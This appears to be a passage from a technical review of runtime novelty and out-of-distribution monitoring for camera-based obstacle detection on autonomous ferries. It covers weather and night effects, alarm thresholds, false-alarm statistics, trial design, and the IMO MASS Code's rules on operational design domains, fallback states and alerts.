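*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that the two kinds of shift can also occur together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car that has to take a tunnel because a bridge is closed. Similarly, a ferry diverted to a cargo port could meet unfamiliar quays and unfamiliar floating objects on the same trip.

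A scene alarm is more useful if it includes the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to identify the type of shift instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, because the risks and remedies differ by type. On a ferry, for example, a wiper can clear a wet lens but not fog.

### What changes the image at sea

The image effects listed in this table come mostly from the review by Liu and colleagues and from *MULTIAQUA*. The last column is partly inference from how novelty scores work.

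| Cause | Effect on the image | Effect on an object monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Lower contrast, especially far away | Mainly hides real objects |
| Rain | Bright streaks and a blurred view | Both hides objects and produces false novelties |
| Night | Little light, much noise, bright lamps | Hides unlit objects, and lamps produce false novelties |
| Low sun | Glitter, and areas too bright or dark to show detail | Both |
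| High waves and ship motion | Foam, blur and a moving horizon | Both |
| Spray on the lens | Drops and smears that distort or block the view | Both |
| New waters | Unfamiliar shores, boats and water colours | Mainly produces false novelties |
| Changed camera | Different colours, sharpness or field of view | Mainly produces false novelties |

Fog can raise a scene score while making an object harder to find. In the usual model of haze, the recorded brightness g depends on the true brightness f, the brightness of the haze A, and the share t of the object's light that reaches the camera:

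g = f t + A (1 − t)

Suppose the container has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the water 0.3 and the fog 0.8. In fog with a visibility of about 200 metres, t is roughly 0.3 at a distance of 80 metres, so the camera records 0.62 for the container and 0.65 for the water. A whole-image monitor would probably detect that both are much brighter than usual, but the difference between them has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.03.

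Ship motion blurs images more at dusk, when the camera needs longer exposures. If the bow pitches at 5 degrees a second during a 1/20-second exposure, the image from the ferry's assumed camera blurs vertically by about 5 pixels, and the container at 80 metres is only 7 pixels high.

New waters and new cameras can cause alarms even when every object is clearly visible. For example, KNet detected many false obstacles after training only on sea images, and the road activation monitor raised alarms on other collections.

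### Which conditions do the most harm

In the LaRS tests, rain and dirty lenses did the most harm, while sun glitter and wakes did as little harm as fog. The result for fog may be too optimistic, because annotators marked regions they could not reliably outline as "ignore", so an object that fog hid completely would not count as a miss. The poor night result is based on few images. Only 46 of the 4,006 images in LaRS show night scenes, so the test set probably contains about 14.

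These tests measured how well networks find obstacles in general. For novelty scores, the closest evidence comes from roads. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, collected 468 images from the internet that show unfamiliar objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, 250 of them in clear weather and 218 in bad weather or at night. They set each method's threshold to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels and measured how many ordinary pixels it also flagged:

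| Method | Clear weather | Bad weather or night |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 68% | 83% |
| RPL, trained on images with pasted objects | 44% | 61% |
| RPL with more realistic training images and a combined energy and entropy score | 33% | 47% |

Sandstorms, blizzards and rain harmed detection the most, while night and fog harmed it less. The clear and bad-weather images show different objects in different places, so weather may not explain the whole difference. The objects are large, covering 13% of the pixels on average. Fog and darkness could do more harm at sea, where the objects that matter are often small and far away and there are no street lamps as there are on roads.

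### What darkness does to segmentation

*MULTIAQUA* provides the best maritime measurement of a single kind of shift, in this case from day to night. It recorded a river, a lake and the coast in Slovenia with a colour camera, a thermal camera, lidar and other sensors. It trained networks only on daytime images, then tested them on 200 images from one night trip on the Ljubljanica river.

The table gives the overlap between predicted and labelled areas. "Floating obstacles" covers boats, buoys, swimmers, animals and anything else surrounded by water.

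| Inputs and training | Day, all classes | Night, all classes | Night, floating obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 94.3% | 38.2% | 11.9% |
| Colour, thermal and lidar, ordinary training | 88.8% | 50.5% | 10.9% |
| Colour, thermal and lidar, changed training | 93.6% | 74.3% | 37.3% |
| The same network, without the colour image at night | – | 74.5% | 38.1% |

Adding thermal and lidar sensors did not help with floating obstacles until the researchers changed the training. By day, colour images contain nearly everything a network needs, so it learns little from the other sensors. The new training runs the network twice on each example, the second time with the colour image set to zero, so it has to learn to find obstacles from the thermal and lidar data alone. During training, the network also produces one set of labels from the colour image and another from the thermal and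 lidar data, which improved the results slightly.

At night, the retrained network did slightly better without the colour image, so the colour camera added nothing useful. A ship's software would need to detect this, and the researchers suggest adding a module that estimates the quality of each sensor's data.

These figures measure area, so 11.9% doesn't mean that the camera-only network missed 88% of obstacles. The comparison between sensors may favour the thermal camera, because annotators used thermal pictures to label the night images. The daytime figures come from the same trips as the training images, so some of the drop at night could be due to the new trip rather than the darkness. But the drop is too large for these issues to account for all of it.

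The night trip mostly involved known objects, such as boats and riverbanks, in a shifted scene. The network still failed, so a monitor should have raised an alarm about the scene rather than a new object.

### Separate scores for scene and object

The most direct way to tell a changed scene from a new object is to compute a score for each. The scene score could come from image brightness and contrast or from a detector's internal values, averaged over the frame. The object score would apply to one box or patch of pixels. A high scene score with a low object score suggests fog, darkness or a new place, and the reverse suggests something unfamiliar in the water.

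In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019), Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues gave a road-scene network two outputs, one for the class of each pixel and one for whether the pixel is an outlier. They trained the outlier output on road images with pictures of other things pasted in. This separates detecting new objects from classifying pixels, but the outlier output can still react to weather.

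Using two scores also increases false alarms. If each score independently flags 5% of ordinary images, nearly 10% will have at least one alarm. Either score can also rise because of something the other is meant to detect. A large unknown object close to the bow changes the whole image, and a patch of drifting fog can look like an object.

### A threshold for each condition

Fog usually raises the object scores of familiar boats, so a threshold set in clear weather will flag too many of them. Developers can set a separate threshold for each condition, using ordinary images taken in it. In an invented example, all scores follow bell curves. Familiar objects average 0.20 in clear weather and 0.40 in fog, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.09. Containers average 0.60 in both, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

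| Weather | Threshold | Familiar objects flagged | Containers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.30 | 5% | 99% |
| Fog | 0.30 | 87% | 99% |
| Fog | 0.55 | 5% | 66% |

The higher threshold brings false alarms in fog back to 5%, but the monitor misses a third of the containers. Changing the threshold can't restore the difference between boats and containers that the fog removed. The table also leaves out containers that the detector never draws a box around, and these would be more common in fog.

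The software must also select the right threshold for the conditions. If it uses the fog threshold on a clear day, it will miss a third of the containers for no benefit. In the road tests by Taylor and colleagues, the camera alone did not reliably identify fog, so a ferry would probably need a visibility sensor. A clock and a light sensor could identify night, and an inertial sensor could measure the ship's motion.

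Collecting enough images is another difficulty. Three levels of light, three of visibility and three sea states make 27 combinations, and some, such as dense fog at night, are rare and dangerous to film. Liu and colleagues report that most public maritime datasets come mainly from clear weather and that benchmarks rarely record how bad the visibility was. They describe a system, Weather-OD, that trains a separate detector for each kind of weather and switches between them. It also needs enough images of each kind of weather and a reliable way to identify the weather. A brief search found no published test of condition-specific alarm thresholds at sea.

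Other methods adjust to new conditions automatically. *ATTA* (2023) adapts a road-scene network while it is running. It reports that earlier methods often mistook unfamiliar road surfaces, weather and camera views for anomalies, and that adaptation reduced these errors. Gradual adaptation could be risky on a ship, because the software might come to treat a worsening view as normal when salt slowly builds up on the lens.

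*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) relies on changes in weather affecting known and unknown objects alike. It processes images in small batches and tracks how both groups move in the network's feature space. On a large test of everyday photographs, some existing detectors fell to an AUROC of around 0.5 under such changes, no better than guessing. The new method improved AUROC by at least 9 points. However, the test batches mix known and unknown objects, while a ferry might cross for months without meeting an unknown object such as a container. The method would then have little information about what unknown objects look like in the current weather.

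### Training a monitor to ignore the weather

Developers can also train on varied conditions so that weather has less effect on the scores. Liu and colleagues describe simple ways to simulate these conditions, such as darkening each training image by a random amount or adding artificial haze or rain streaks. Generative models can produce more realistic weather, but they sometimes distort the edges of objects.

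Training only on varied conditions can make a network worse at detecting unknown objects. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two sets of road scenes. One contains real images of bad weather and night with unknown objects added by software, and the other is fully simulated. The table shows the share of ordinary pixels flagged as anomalous when the threshold catches 95% of the anomalous ones, and the mIoU for known classes on the edited images.

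| Training | Ordinary pixels flagged, edited images | Ordinary pixels flagged, simulated images | mIoU, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56% | 73% | 47% |
| Varied colours and blur | 73% | 81% | 49% |
| Pasted unknown objects (PEBAL) | 14% | 48% | 46% |
| New weather and unknown objects in the same images | 1% | 19% | 54% |

Training with varied colours and blur made the network slightly better at labelling known classes in the edited images but worse at finding unknown objects, apparently because it had learned to be confident about anything that looked unusual. Training on pasted objects made the network uncertain about familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions as well as about unknown objects.

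Gao and colleagues addressed both problems by generating training images that contain new weather and unknown objects together. They then trained a score u to meet three goals. An unknown object should score higher than a known object in ordinary conditions, and also higher than a known object in changed conditions. The known object should score about the same in both. For an unknown object o and a known object c in changed conditions, the penalty is

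max(0, λ − (u_o − u_c))

where λ is the gap that the developers want. Suppose λ is 1, a container scores 3.0 and a boat in fog scores 2.8. The gap is only 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8, and training lowers the boat's score, raises the container's, or both.

The 1% on edited images is probably too low for real bad weather. RPL, one of the methods that Xia and colleagues tested, also flagged only about 1.2% of ordinary pixels on these edited images, but it flagged 61% on their bad-weather images from the internet. The two sets show different scenes and objects, but editing may also leave traces that make the added objects easier to find.

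Training a monitor to score a boat the same in fog as in clear weather has a serious drawback, because the monitor is trained to give that score even when the ship's detector can no longer find the boat. A monitor trained to treat night images as ordinary might therefore have given no warning throughout the *MULTIAQUA* night trip, even though the camera-only network was failing.

To avoid this, developers could remove the effect of weather from the object score only, and keep a separate scene alarm based on the detector's measured performance. They would test the detector on known objects in each condition and set the alarm to go off in conditions where the detector misses too many. The alarm might then go off in heavy rain but not in light drizzle. The tests would still not show how well the detector finds unknown objects, which it may start missing in milder conditions.

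Software can also try to remove the haze or darkness before the detector runs. The review covers many such methods, including networks that handle haze, rain, snow and low light together. They may help the detector, but removing haze amplifies noise as well as contrast. In the fog example, restoring the original difference between the container and the water multiplies both that difference and the camera's noise by 3.3. A monitor that runs on the cleaned image may also fail to detect that the original was poor.

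### Persistence and motion

Comparing several frames can separate causes that look alike in a single frame. Rain streaks change from frame to frame, and a patch of foam usually breaks up within seconds. A smear on the lens stays at the same pixels while the view behind it moves. Fog affects most of the image and usually changes slowly.

A container drifting slowly ahead of the ferry moves through the image in a predictable way. With the camera 5 metres above the water, the container's waterline is 69 pixels below the horizon at 80 metres. About five seconds later, at 60 metres, it should be 92 pixels below. Something that follows this path is probably a real object on the water, even if the detector can't classify it.

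The calculation needs a horizon, which fog and darkness can hide. If the software then assumes the camera is level, one degree of pitch shifts the container by 19 pixels and can make it appear 63 metres away instead of 80. An inertial sensor can correct for this. Liu and colleagues also describe systems that steady the image with both a motorised mount and software.

Earlier frames may help in the dark. On LaRS, Žust and colleagues found that WaSR-T, which uses five earlier frames, was barely better than WaSR overall but had an advantage over single-frame networks at night. The review also describes an infrared detector that uses changes over time to tell targets from waves.

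Requiring a detection to persist over several frames delays the alarm and can discard real objects. Waves may cover a half-submerged container in some frames, so a rule that rejects brief detections as foam could reject the container too. Persistence also can't show that an object is new, since a moored boat is at least as steady as a container. It is therefore more useful for checking object alarms than for scoring novelty.

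### No measurement at sea

No maritime study seems to have measured how well a monitor separates new objects from changes in weather, light or sea state. LaRS and MULTIAQUA show how conditions affect the detection of mostly familiar obstacles, but neither labels which objects are new to the network. Christensen and colleagues tested unusual hazards, including a real person in the water and warning signs that AI had added to images. They used scenes from a sheltered harbour and measured how well models understood the hazards, not whether a score could distinguish them from fog or darkness.

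Researchers could test this directly by filming the same stretch of water with and without the same set of floating objects, in clear weather and in fog, and reporting how often the scene alarm and the object alarm each go off in all four cases. Until someone does this, the main evidence that a system can tell a change in conditions from a new object is the road results, which come mostly from edited or simulated images.

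## Measuring false alarms and missed novelties at sea

The embedding monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested flagged about 4% of ordinary maritime images. At one image a second, this is 0.04 × 3,600, or 144 flagged images an hour. They set the threshold at the 95% quantile, which implies a rate of about 5%, or 180 an hour. Neither rate was measured on a vessel under way. In their harbour run, a person triggered the alert by hand, so the run tested the response to an alarm but not how often alarms occur.

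If a monitor flags the same patch of foam in every image for ten seconds, an operator experiences one false alarm. AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, counts false alarms this way in a contest on detecting aircraft from a drone. It counts false tracks, where a track is a series of detections that the software attributes to one object. In its worked example, software processed 2,399 frames, about four minutes of video, and produced two false tracks, a rate of 30 false alarms an hour. If each track had lasted five seconds, counting frames would have given 1,500 an hour. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) counts every frame above the threshold, so its false-alarm figures can't be compared with AIcrowd's.

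### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm. If a monitor flags 4% of ordinary images, and each image is independent of the one before, the probability of three flags in a row is 0.04³, or 0.0064%. This would reduce 144 flagged images an hour to about 0.2 alarms an hour.

However, the same wake or low sun is usually still in view a second later, so one flagged image makes the next more likely to be flagged. The table shows the effect of this, with the monitor flagging 144 images an hour in every row.

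| Chance that the next image is also flagged | Separate runs of flagged images per hour | Runs of at least three images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 138 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 72 | 18 |
| 90% | 14 | 12 |

At 90%, the average run lasts ten images, and the rule removes only about one run in five. Most of the improvement comes from counting each run once.

James, Ford and Molloy (2019), in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, tested a rule that raised an alarm only after enough consecutive detections near the same spot. On real flights, their software looked for small planes against the ground at about 15 frames a second. Requiring detections in 16 consecutive frames, or about one second, left 48 false alarms an hour, while requiring 31 left none in recordings of ten encounters. The false detections probably persisted from frame to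 frame, because if frames were independent, even a spot with a false detection in half of all frames would produce a run of 16 less than once an hour.

In another recording, an aircraft crossed the view without the pilots noticing it. The network detected it only intermittently, so the rule never raised an alarm. James and colleagues suspect this happened because their training data contained only head-on encounters. A ferry's monitor might also detect an unfamiliar object only intermittently, and a strict rule would then discard the most important alarms.

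The rule also delays real alarms. At one image a second, waiting for three flagged images in a row takes at least two seconds longer than waiting for one, and the ferry travels about 8 metres in that time. The delay grows if the monitor flags only some images of the container. If each image independently has a 70% chance of being flagged, getting three in a row takes 6.4 images on average instead of 1.4, and the ferry travels about 20 metres further before the alarm. With a 50% chance, it takes 14 images instead of 2, and the ferry travels about 50 metres further.

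James and colleagues suggest requiring M detections in any N frames instead. If each image has a 50% chance of being flagged, the first five images will include at least three flagged ones half the time, but three flagged in a row only a quarter of the time. Requiring three in five would also produce more false alarms, about 1.2 an hour instead of 0.2 if images were independent.

Another option is to add up the scores, so that one weak image doesn't restart the count. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* uses a cumulative sum for this. Applied to a novelty score s_t, the sum is

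S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − δ)

where δ is slightly above the usual score. The software raises an alarm when S_t passes a limit. With δ at 0.22 and a limit of 0.2, scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.32 and 0.31 give sums of 0.08, 0.06, 0.16 and 0.25, so the alarm comes at the fourth image. A rule that needed three scores in a row above 0.24 would still be waiting. But a persistent wake raises the sum just as a container does.

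Using more frames doesn't always help much. In *TRIM*, a monitor of lidar detectors on road vehicles had a false-alarm rate of 83% per frame at a threshold that caught 95% of failures. Using eight frames instead of one lowered the rate only to 77%. The choice of threshold mattered more, as the strongest version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when it caught half of the failures and 76% when it caught 95%.

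Filtering out one cause of false alarms can remove fewer correct boxes than applying a stricter confidence threshold to every box. When Yalcin and Ekenel discarded all boxes with a confidence below 0.3, they removed most of the false boxes but also 11% of the correct ones. Their reflection filter removed fewer false boxes but lost under 2% of the correct ones.

### Setting a threshold for the whole crossing

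Developers can also set the threshold to limit false alarms per crossing instead of per image. A simple version has three steps:

1. They run the monitor on 99 ordinary crossings and record the highest score in each.
2. They sort the 99 scores.
3. They use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

A new crossing in similar conditions then has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. If the ferry makes three crossings an hour, a crossing with a false alarm occurs about once every seven hours. By contrast, a 5% false alarm rate per image means 180 flagged images an hour.

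*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a more flexible version for robots, with a threshold that changes during the task. It calibrates the threshold on complete successful runs and limits the share of such runs that have a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also limits the chance of any false alarm in an episode. Its monitor gathers evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds.

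Keeping false alarms rare makes the detector less sensitive. The threshold has to be above the highest score from nearly every ordinary crossing, such as the score for a large wake close to the bow, and a small container might never score that high.

A threshold can also stop working as intended when conditions change. *RESCUE* (2026) describes robot tests in which one monitor's threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate in use was 26.5%. A ferry operator should therefore measure the rate again in service, even if the method comes with a guarantee.

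### Alarm rates measured on ships

No published sea trial of a novelty monitor seems to report alarms per hour. The closest available measurements come from systems designed to detect a single known target.

In *Automatic Round-the-Clock Detection of Whales for Mitigation from Underwater Noise Impacts* (2013), Zitterbart, Kindermann and colleagues tested a thermal camera on the research ship Polarstern. The system scanned the whole horizon five times a second for whale blows and alerted an observer, who could check a replay. It gave about six false alerts an hour, many of them caused by birds.

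The alerts came in clusters. Of the two-hour watches, 45% had none, while flocks of birds and floating ice sometimes caused more than one a minute. If false alerts had occurred independently at a steady six an hour, only about six in a million two-hour watches would have had none. A short trial could therefore easily record no false alerts from a system that averages six an hour. *ETAW*, a study of the limits of thermal whale detection, also found that glare and rougher seas increased false alerts.

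Man-overboard detectors have much lower false-alarm rates. COTS Journal's *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system* gives the maker's account of a trial on a ship in the Mediterranean. Over more than 90 days, the system averaged 0.45 false alarms a day, or one every 53 hours. The trial included more than 100 simulated falls, by day and night, and the system detected all of them. An independent classification body witnessed the tests. The system's task is narrower than a novelty monitor's because it only has to detect a person falling near the hull, not anything unusual ahead.

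ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2020), the standard behind this trial, could be a model for novelty monitors. It sets separate shipboard requirements for detection and for false alarms. The trial had to show at least 95% detection and fewer than one false alarm a day. The standard covers only a stated range of environmental conditions and a test dummy of a stated size. According to the standard, nobody can currently quantify how much performance suffers outside these limits.

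A person can also filter alarms before they reach the bridge. The Maritime Executive's *Woods Hole and Matson Test Out Real Time Whale Detection System* describes a system in which a reviewer checks each probable whale within 15 seconds so that captains don't receive false alerts. The captain's false-alarm rate is then a poor measure of the reviewer's workload, so a trial should report both. The ferry would travel about 60 metres during a 15-second check.

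False alarm rates also depend on how much area the camera covers. Lighthouse Avionics' *Low altitude low cost networkable virtual control tower* sets a goal of fewer than 0.3 false aircraft tracks per hour per square mile. The ferry's 60-degree camera covers about 0.05 square miles out to 500 metres, so meeting the same goal would mean fewer than one false track every 66 hours.

### One real novelty in 100 hours

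How far an operator can trust an alarm depends on how rare real novelties are. If a ferry meets n novelties an hour, catches a share d of them and has f false alarms an hour, the share of its alarms that are real is

dn / (dn + f)

The next table assumes one novelty per 100 hours, of which the monitor catches 90%. It counts each novelty as a single alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100 hours | Alarms that are real |
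|---|---|---|
| 144 an hour (every flagged image) | 14,400 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 12 an hour (runs of three or more, from the 90% row above) | 1,200 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 6 an hour (as for the whale detector) | 600 | 1 in 670 |
| 0.45 a day (as for the man-overboard detector) | 1.9 | 1 in 3 |

At six false alarms an hour, even perfect detection would only raise the share of alarms that are real from 1 in 670 to 1 in 600. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 100 hours, or one in roughly 400,000 images at one image a second.

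False alarms add up when one operator supervises several vessels. With three ferries, each producing six false alarms an hour, the operator would get a false alarm about every three minutes, but a real alarm only about every 37 hours.

### What a small test can show

Christensen and colleagues' monitor caught ten anomalies out of ten. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For an observed share p̂ in n independent trials, it runs between

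[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When every trial succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). For ten out of ten this is 10 / 13.84, or about 72%. For 4 false alarms in 100 images, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 10%, or from roughly 60 to 350 flagged images an hour.

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − m)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so a higher miss rate would probably have produced at least one miss. To support a miss rate below 1%, a trial needs about 300 separate novel encounters with no misses.

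The same rule works for hours. About 300 hours without a false alarm support a rate below one per 100 hours. With one false alarm in those 300 hours, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per 100 hours, and the trial would have to run for about 475 hours in total, with no second false alarm, to bring the limit back down to one per 100 hours.

A ferry could collect the 300 false-alarm hours in a month of ten-hour days. But data from July alone would be of little use for predicting false alarms in November, and the clustered whale alerts show that a quiet period can be misleading. A trial should spread the hours over different seasons, sea states and times of day.

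The 300 encounters are much harder to collect. At one novelty per 100 hours, a ferry would need 30,000 hours, or nearly seven years of twelve-hour days. Ten ferries would need about eight months. Testers therefore have to stage most of the encounters.

### Encounters and range

Missed novelties should be counted by encounter, which is one approach to one object, from when it comes into view until the ferry has passed it. If they were counted by image, flagging one container in fifty images would make up for missing another in the score, even though the ferry could still hit the one it missed.

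Two monitors with the same detection rate per image can miss different numbers of obstacles. If a test set has 50 images of each of ten containers, a monitor that flags 40 images of every container detects all ten. A monitor that flags every image of eight containers and none of the other two also flags 400 of the 500 images, so both have a detection rate of 80% per image, but the second misses two containers completely.

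Counting images also makes a test look more precise than it is. The Wilson interval is 76% to 83% for 400 successes in 500 independent trials, but 49% to 94% for 8 in 10.

In the whale trial, the system detected 82% of the 303 single blows that observers recorded within 5 kilometres, and 24 of 26 encounters on another expedition. The rate for encounters is higher because an encounter usually offers several chances to detect a whale. One of the missed encounters happened on a windy day with a lot of floating ice, and the whales may have been far away. In the other, a blue whale surfaced right in front of the ship, probably too close for the camera to see.

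An alarm that sounds only when the ferry hits the container shouldn't count as a detection. Trials therefore have to report the distance to the obstacle at the first alarm, after applying any repeated-alarm rule. If the rule adds a wait of 14 seconds and a person needs 20 seconds to take over, the ferry covers about 140 metres before anyone steers or slows down.

*RESCUE* shows that a low false-alarm rate doesn't make alarms timely. All the monitors it tested raised most of their alarms too late for the robot to recover. In some tests, however, the chance to recover ended so early that a randomly timed alarm would also have been late 73% of the time. One monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, yet acting on its alarms still did more harm than good.

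Aviation researchers already report range and false alarms together. James and colleagues plot the average detection range against false alarms per hour for different numbers of required frames. With 31 required frames, the average range was 1,560 metres, with a standard error of 109 metres over ten encounters. This implies that single encounters typically differed from the average by about 345 metres, so researchers running a ferry trial should also report the shortest ranges.

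*A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* reports an average detection range of 1,635 metres with no false alarms. But the researchers chose the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms on those same recordings, so a false-alarm count of zero was guaranteed. A ferry trial should use a threshold set beforehand.

Another approach is to require a detection rate at a given distance. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard for small drones that requires the system to be tracking another aircraft at a stated range with a probability of more than 95%. It also limits the error in the estimated range to 15%. In real flights, the paper's camera system met the 95% requirement out to 700 metres. A comparable target for a ferry would be an alarm at 150 metres or more in 95% of encounters.

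### Where test novelties come from

Withholding a known class is the easiest way to get real images for testing. Developers leave one kind of object out of both the training data and the nominal data, then test whether the monitor flags it, much like the withheld-category test for segmentation. The withheld objects tend to be ones that people often photograph, such as kayaks. A kayak may resemble the remaining classes far more than a container does, which makes the kayak harder for a novelty score to flag but easier for a segmentation network to find.

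Staged objects give the most useful detection figures, because researchers know what is in the water and how far away it is. They could tow or anchor a container, a log and a dummy, then approach each from several directions. But 300 approaches to one container without a miss would support a miss rate below 1% only for that container, not for unknown obstacles in general, so the trial needs many different objects as well as many approaches.

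Safety limits the encounters researchers can stage. James and colleagues kept the aircraft in their head-on tests more than 60 metres apart vertically. To imitate a true collision course, they filmed one aircraft following another and played the recording backwards. A ferry crew staging a test would probably also choose calm days and a container that floats high enough to recover. Ghosh and colleagues used a collection of planned aircraft flights in which only 5% of sequences have poor visibility.

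Encounters are also far more frequent in staged collections than in service. AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge* describes this collection as 4,943 sequences of about two minutes, each typically with at most one planned encounter. One encounter every two minutes is 3,000 times as frequent as one per 100 hours. The share of alarms that are real would therefore be much higher on such a collection than in service, even if the monitor worked equally well in both.

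Edited images can show hazards that are too dangerous to stage, such as a burning dock, but edited hazards may be easier to notice than real ones. In the main part of Christensen and colleagues' study, most models did well on edited scenes with fires and warning signs but had trouble with a real diver's flag and a real person in the water. The researchers think this was mainly because the flag and the person were small and rare, not because the images were unedited. Edited images are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for estimating a detection rate.

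Logged near misses are the most realistic source, but a log contains only what somebody noticed. If the operator keeps only the recordings in which the monitor raised an alarm, the recordings of its misses are lost and its detection rate appears to be 100%.

The whale trial had this problem even with independent observers. The observers spotted only about 63% of the blows that the system detected, and the system detected 82% of the blows they spotted. If the two missed blows independently, there were about 480 blows in all, and both missed about 30. Both estimates are probably too low, since faint blows are hard for both to detect. Logs also tend to lack details. Observers on one expedition recorded 34 encounters, but 5 had no precise time, the camera wasn't working during 3 others, and the observers didn't record distances.

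A ferry operator could reduce this bias by recording continuously and having people review a random sample of the video, including periods without alarms. Novelties are so rare that the sample would contain few of them, so its main use would be to show which kinds of object the staged tests should include.

Test encounters must be separate from those used in development, whatever their source. Zitterbart and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 on new clips from the same whale encounters as its training data. On a test set that included clips from another expedition, it scored 0.98 at night but 0.90 by day.

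### A minimum report

A monitor trial should report at least the following:

- the camera's height, resolution and field of view, and the number of images a second
- the threshold, how the developers set it, and whether they fixed it before the trial
- the repeated-alarm rule, and how long a gap separates one alarm from the next
- what counts as a false alarm, including whether an alarm in fog counts as false if the detector still works
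- hours of ordinary operation in each combination of light, visibility, sea state and place, and hours when the monitor was not working
- false alarms per hour with an interval, the share of watches with none, and the rate in the worst watch
- the number of different novel objects and separate encounters, with an interval for the share missed
- the distance and time to collision at the first alarm in each encounter
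- where the novelties came from, and whether similar objects appeared in the training or nominal data
- how people searched for objects that the monitor missed, including those that never got a box

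## What ship rules require when perception leaves its design conditions

The first international rules for autonomous ships, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS) Code, took effect on 1 July 2026. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted the Code in May. The text is an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The Code is not mandatory, so its provisions describe what ships and their developers "should" do.

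The Code covers only cargo ships subject to SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea. It would not apply to the ferry, which carries passengers. But a small cargo ship with the same cameras could meet the same container, so the ferry still works as an example.

### From the design domain to the fallback state

The Code separates the limits of each system from the limits of the whole ship. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". The ODD covers external conditions, such as place and weather, and internal ones, such as a failing component. The ship's operational envelope (OE) describes what the whole ship can and can't do, and includes the ODDs of its systems.

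The table shows the four states that follow from these limits, with an invented example for each.

| State | When it applies | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its OE | A daytime crossing with everything working |
| Degraded state | A system has left its ODD, but the ship can stay within its OE | It is too dark for the cameras, but radar and a remote operator can make up for them |
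| Fallback state | The ship can't stay within its OE | The radar fails too, and the ferry holds its position |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its OE and not in a fallback state | A thruster fault also prevents the ferry from holding its position |

As a first step, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD (paragraph 8.3.2.2). This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a runtime monitor. If the ferry's documents set a minimum light level of 100 lux for the cameras, a cheap light sensor is enough to check it.

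Below 100 lux, the cameras are outside their ODD, but the ferry may still be within its OE. The OE should cover all reasonably foreseeable degraded states, so it might allow crossings after dark with radar and an operator watching. The developer then has to show that the radar and the operator can replace the cameras. This could be difficult to show for obstacles like a half-submerged container, since radar has coarser resolution than a camera and the operator may be watching the same dark images.

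If the ship can't stay within its operational envelope (OE), it should enter a fallback state. Developers should define in advance how the ship enters this state, stays in it safely and recovers from it, and they should be able to test each part. A ship can have several fallback states for different problems, and the risk assessment may require more than one to be available at any time. A fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, so holding position in a busy shipping lane might not qualify.

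If the fallback state fails too, the ship should activate its contingency plans. The definition of an unsafe state also includes a system "exceeding capabilities" in a way that could directly cause an accident. A detector that misses a container straight ahead arguably fits this definition, even if nothing on the ferry has failed.

The Code isn't fully consistent in how it uses "fallback state" and "degraded state". A paragraph on fault tolerance uses "fallback state" for a system that continues to operate at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state. Developers should probably follow the formal definitions.

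### Who gets an alert, and when

Three of the alerts that IMO lists as examples match steps in this chain:

- A critical system has left its ODD or is about to.
- The ship has entered a fallback state or needs to.
- The ship has left its OE and can't enter a fallback state.

The ship should be able to notify the crew on board and the remote operators when it enters a fallback state. The master, who may be ashore if nobody is on board, should receive alerts at all times.

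Early warning is practical for gradual changes. If the light halves every five minutes at dusk, an alert at 200 lux gives the operator five minutes before the cameras reach their limit of 100 lux. A container can appear without that warning, and if the first sign of it comes at 80 metres, the ferry is about 20 seconds from reaching it.

Alerts should also contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. "Camera outside ODD" may be enough at dusk, but for a container the operator also needs its position. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. If the light sensor, the whole-image monitor and the uncertainty estimates all react to dusk, the software should combine their alerts. An operator with several ships should be able to sort alerts by ship and transfer one ship's alerts to another workstation.

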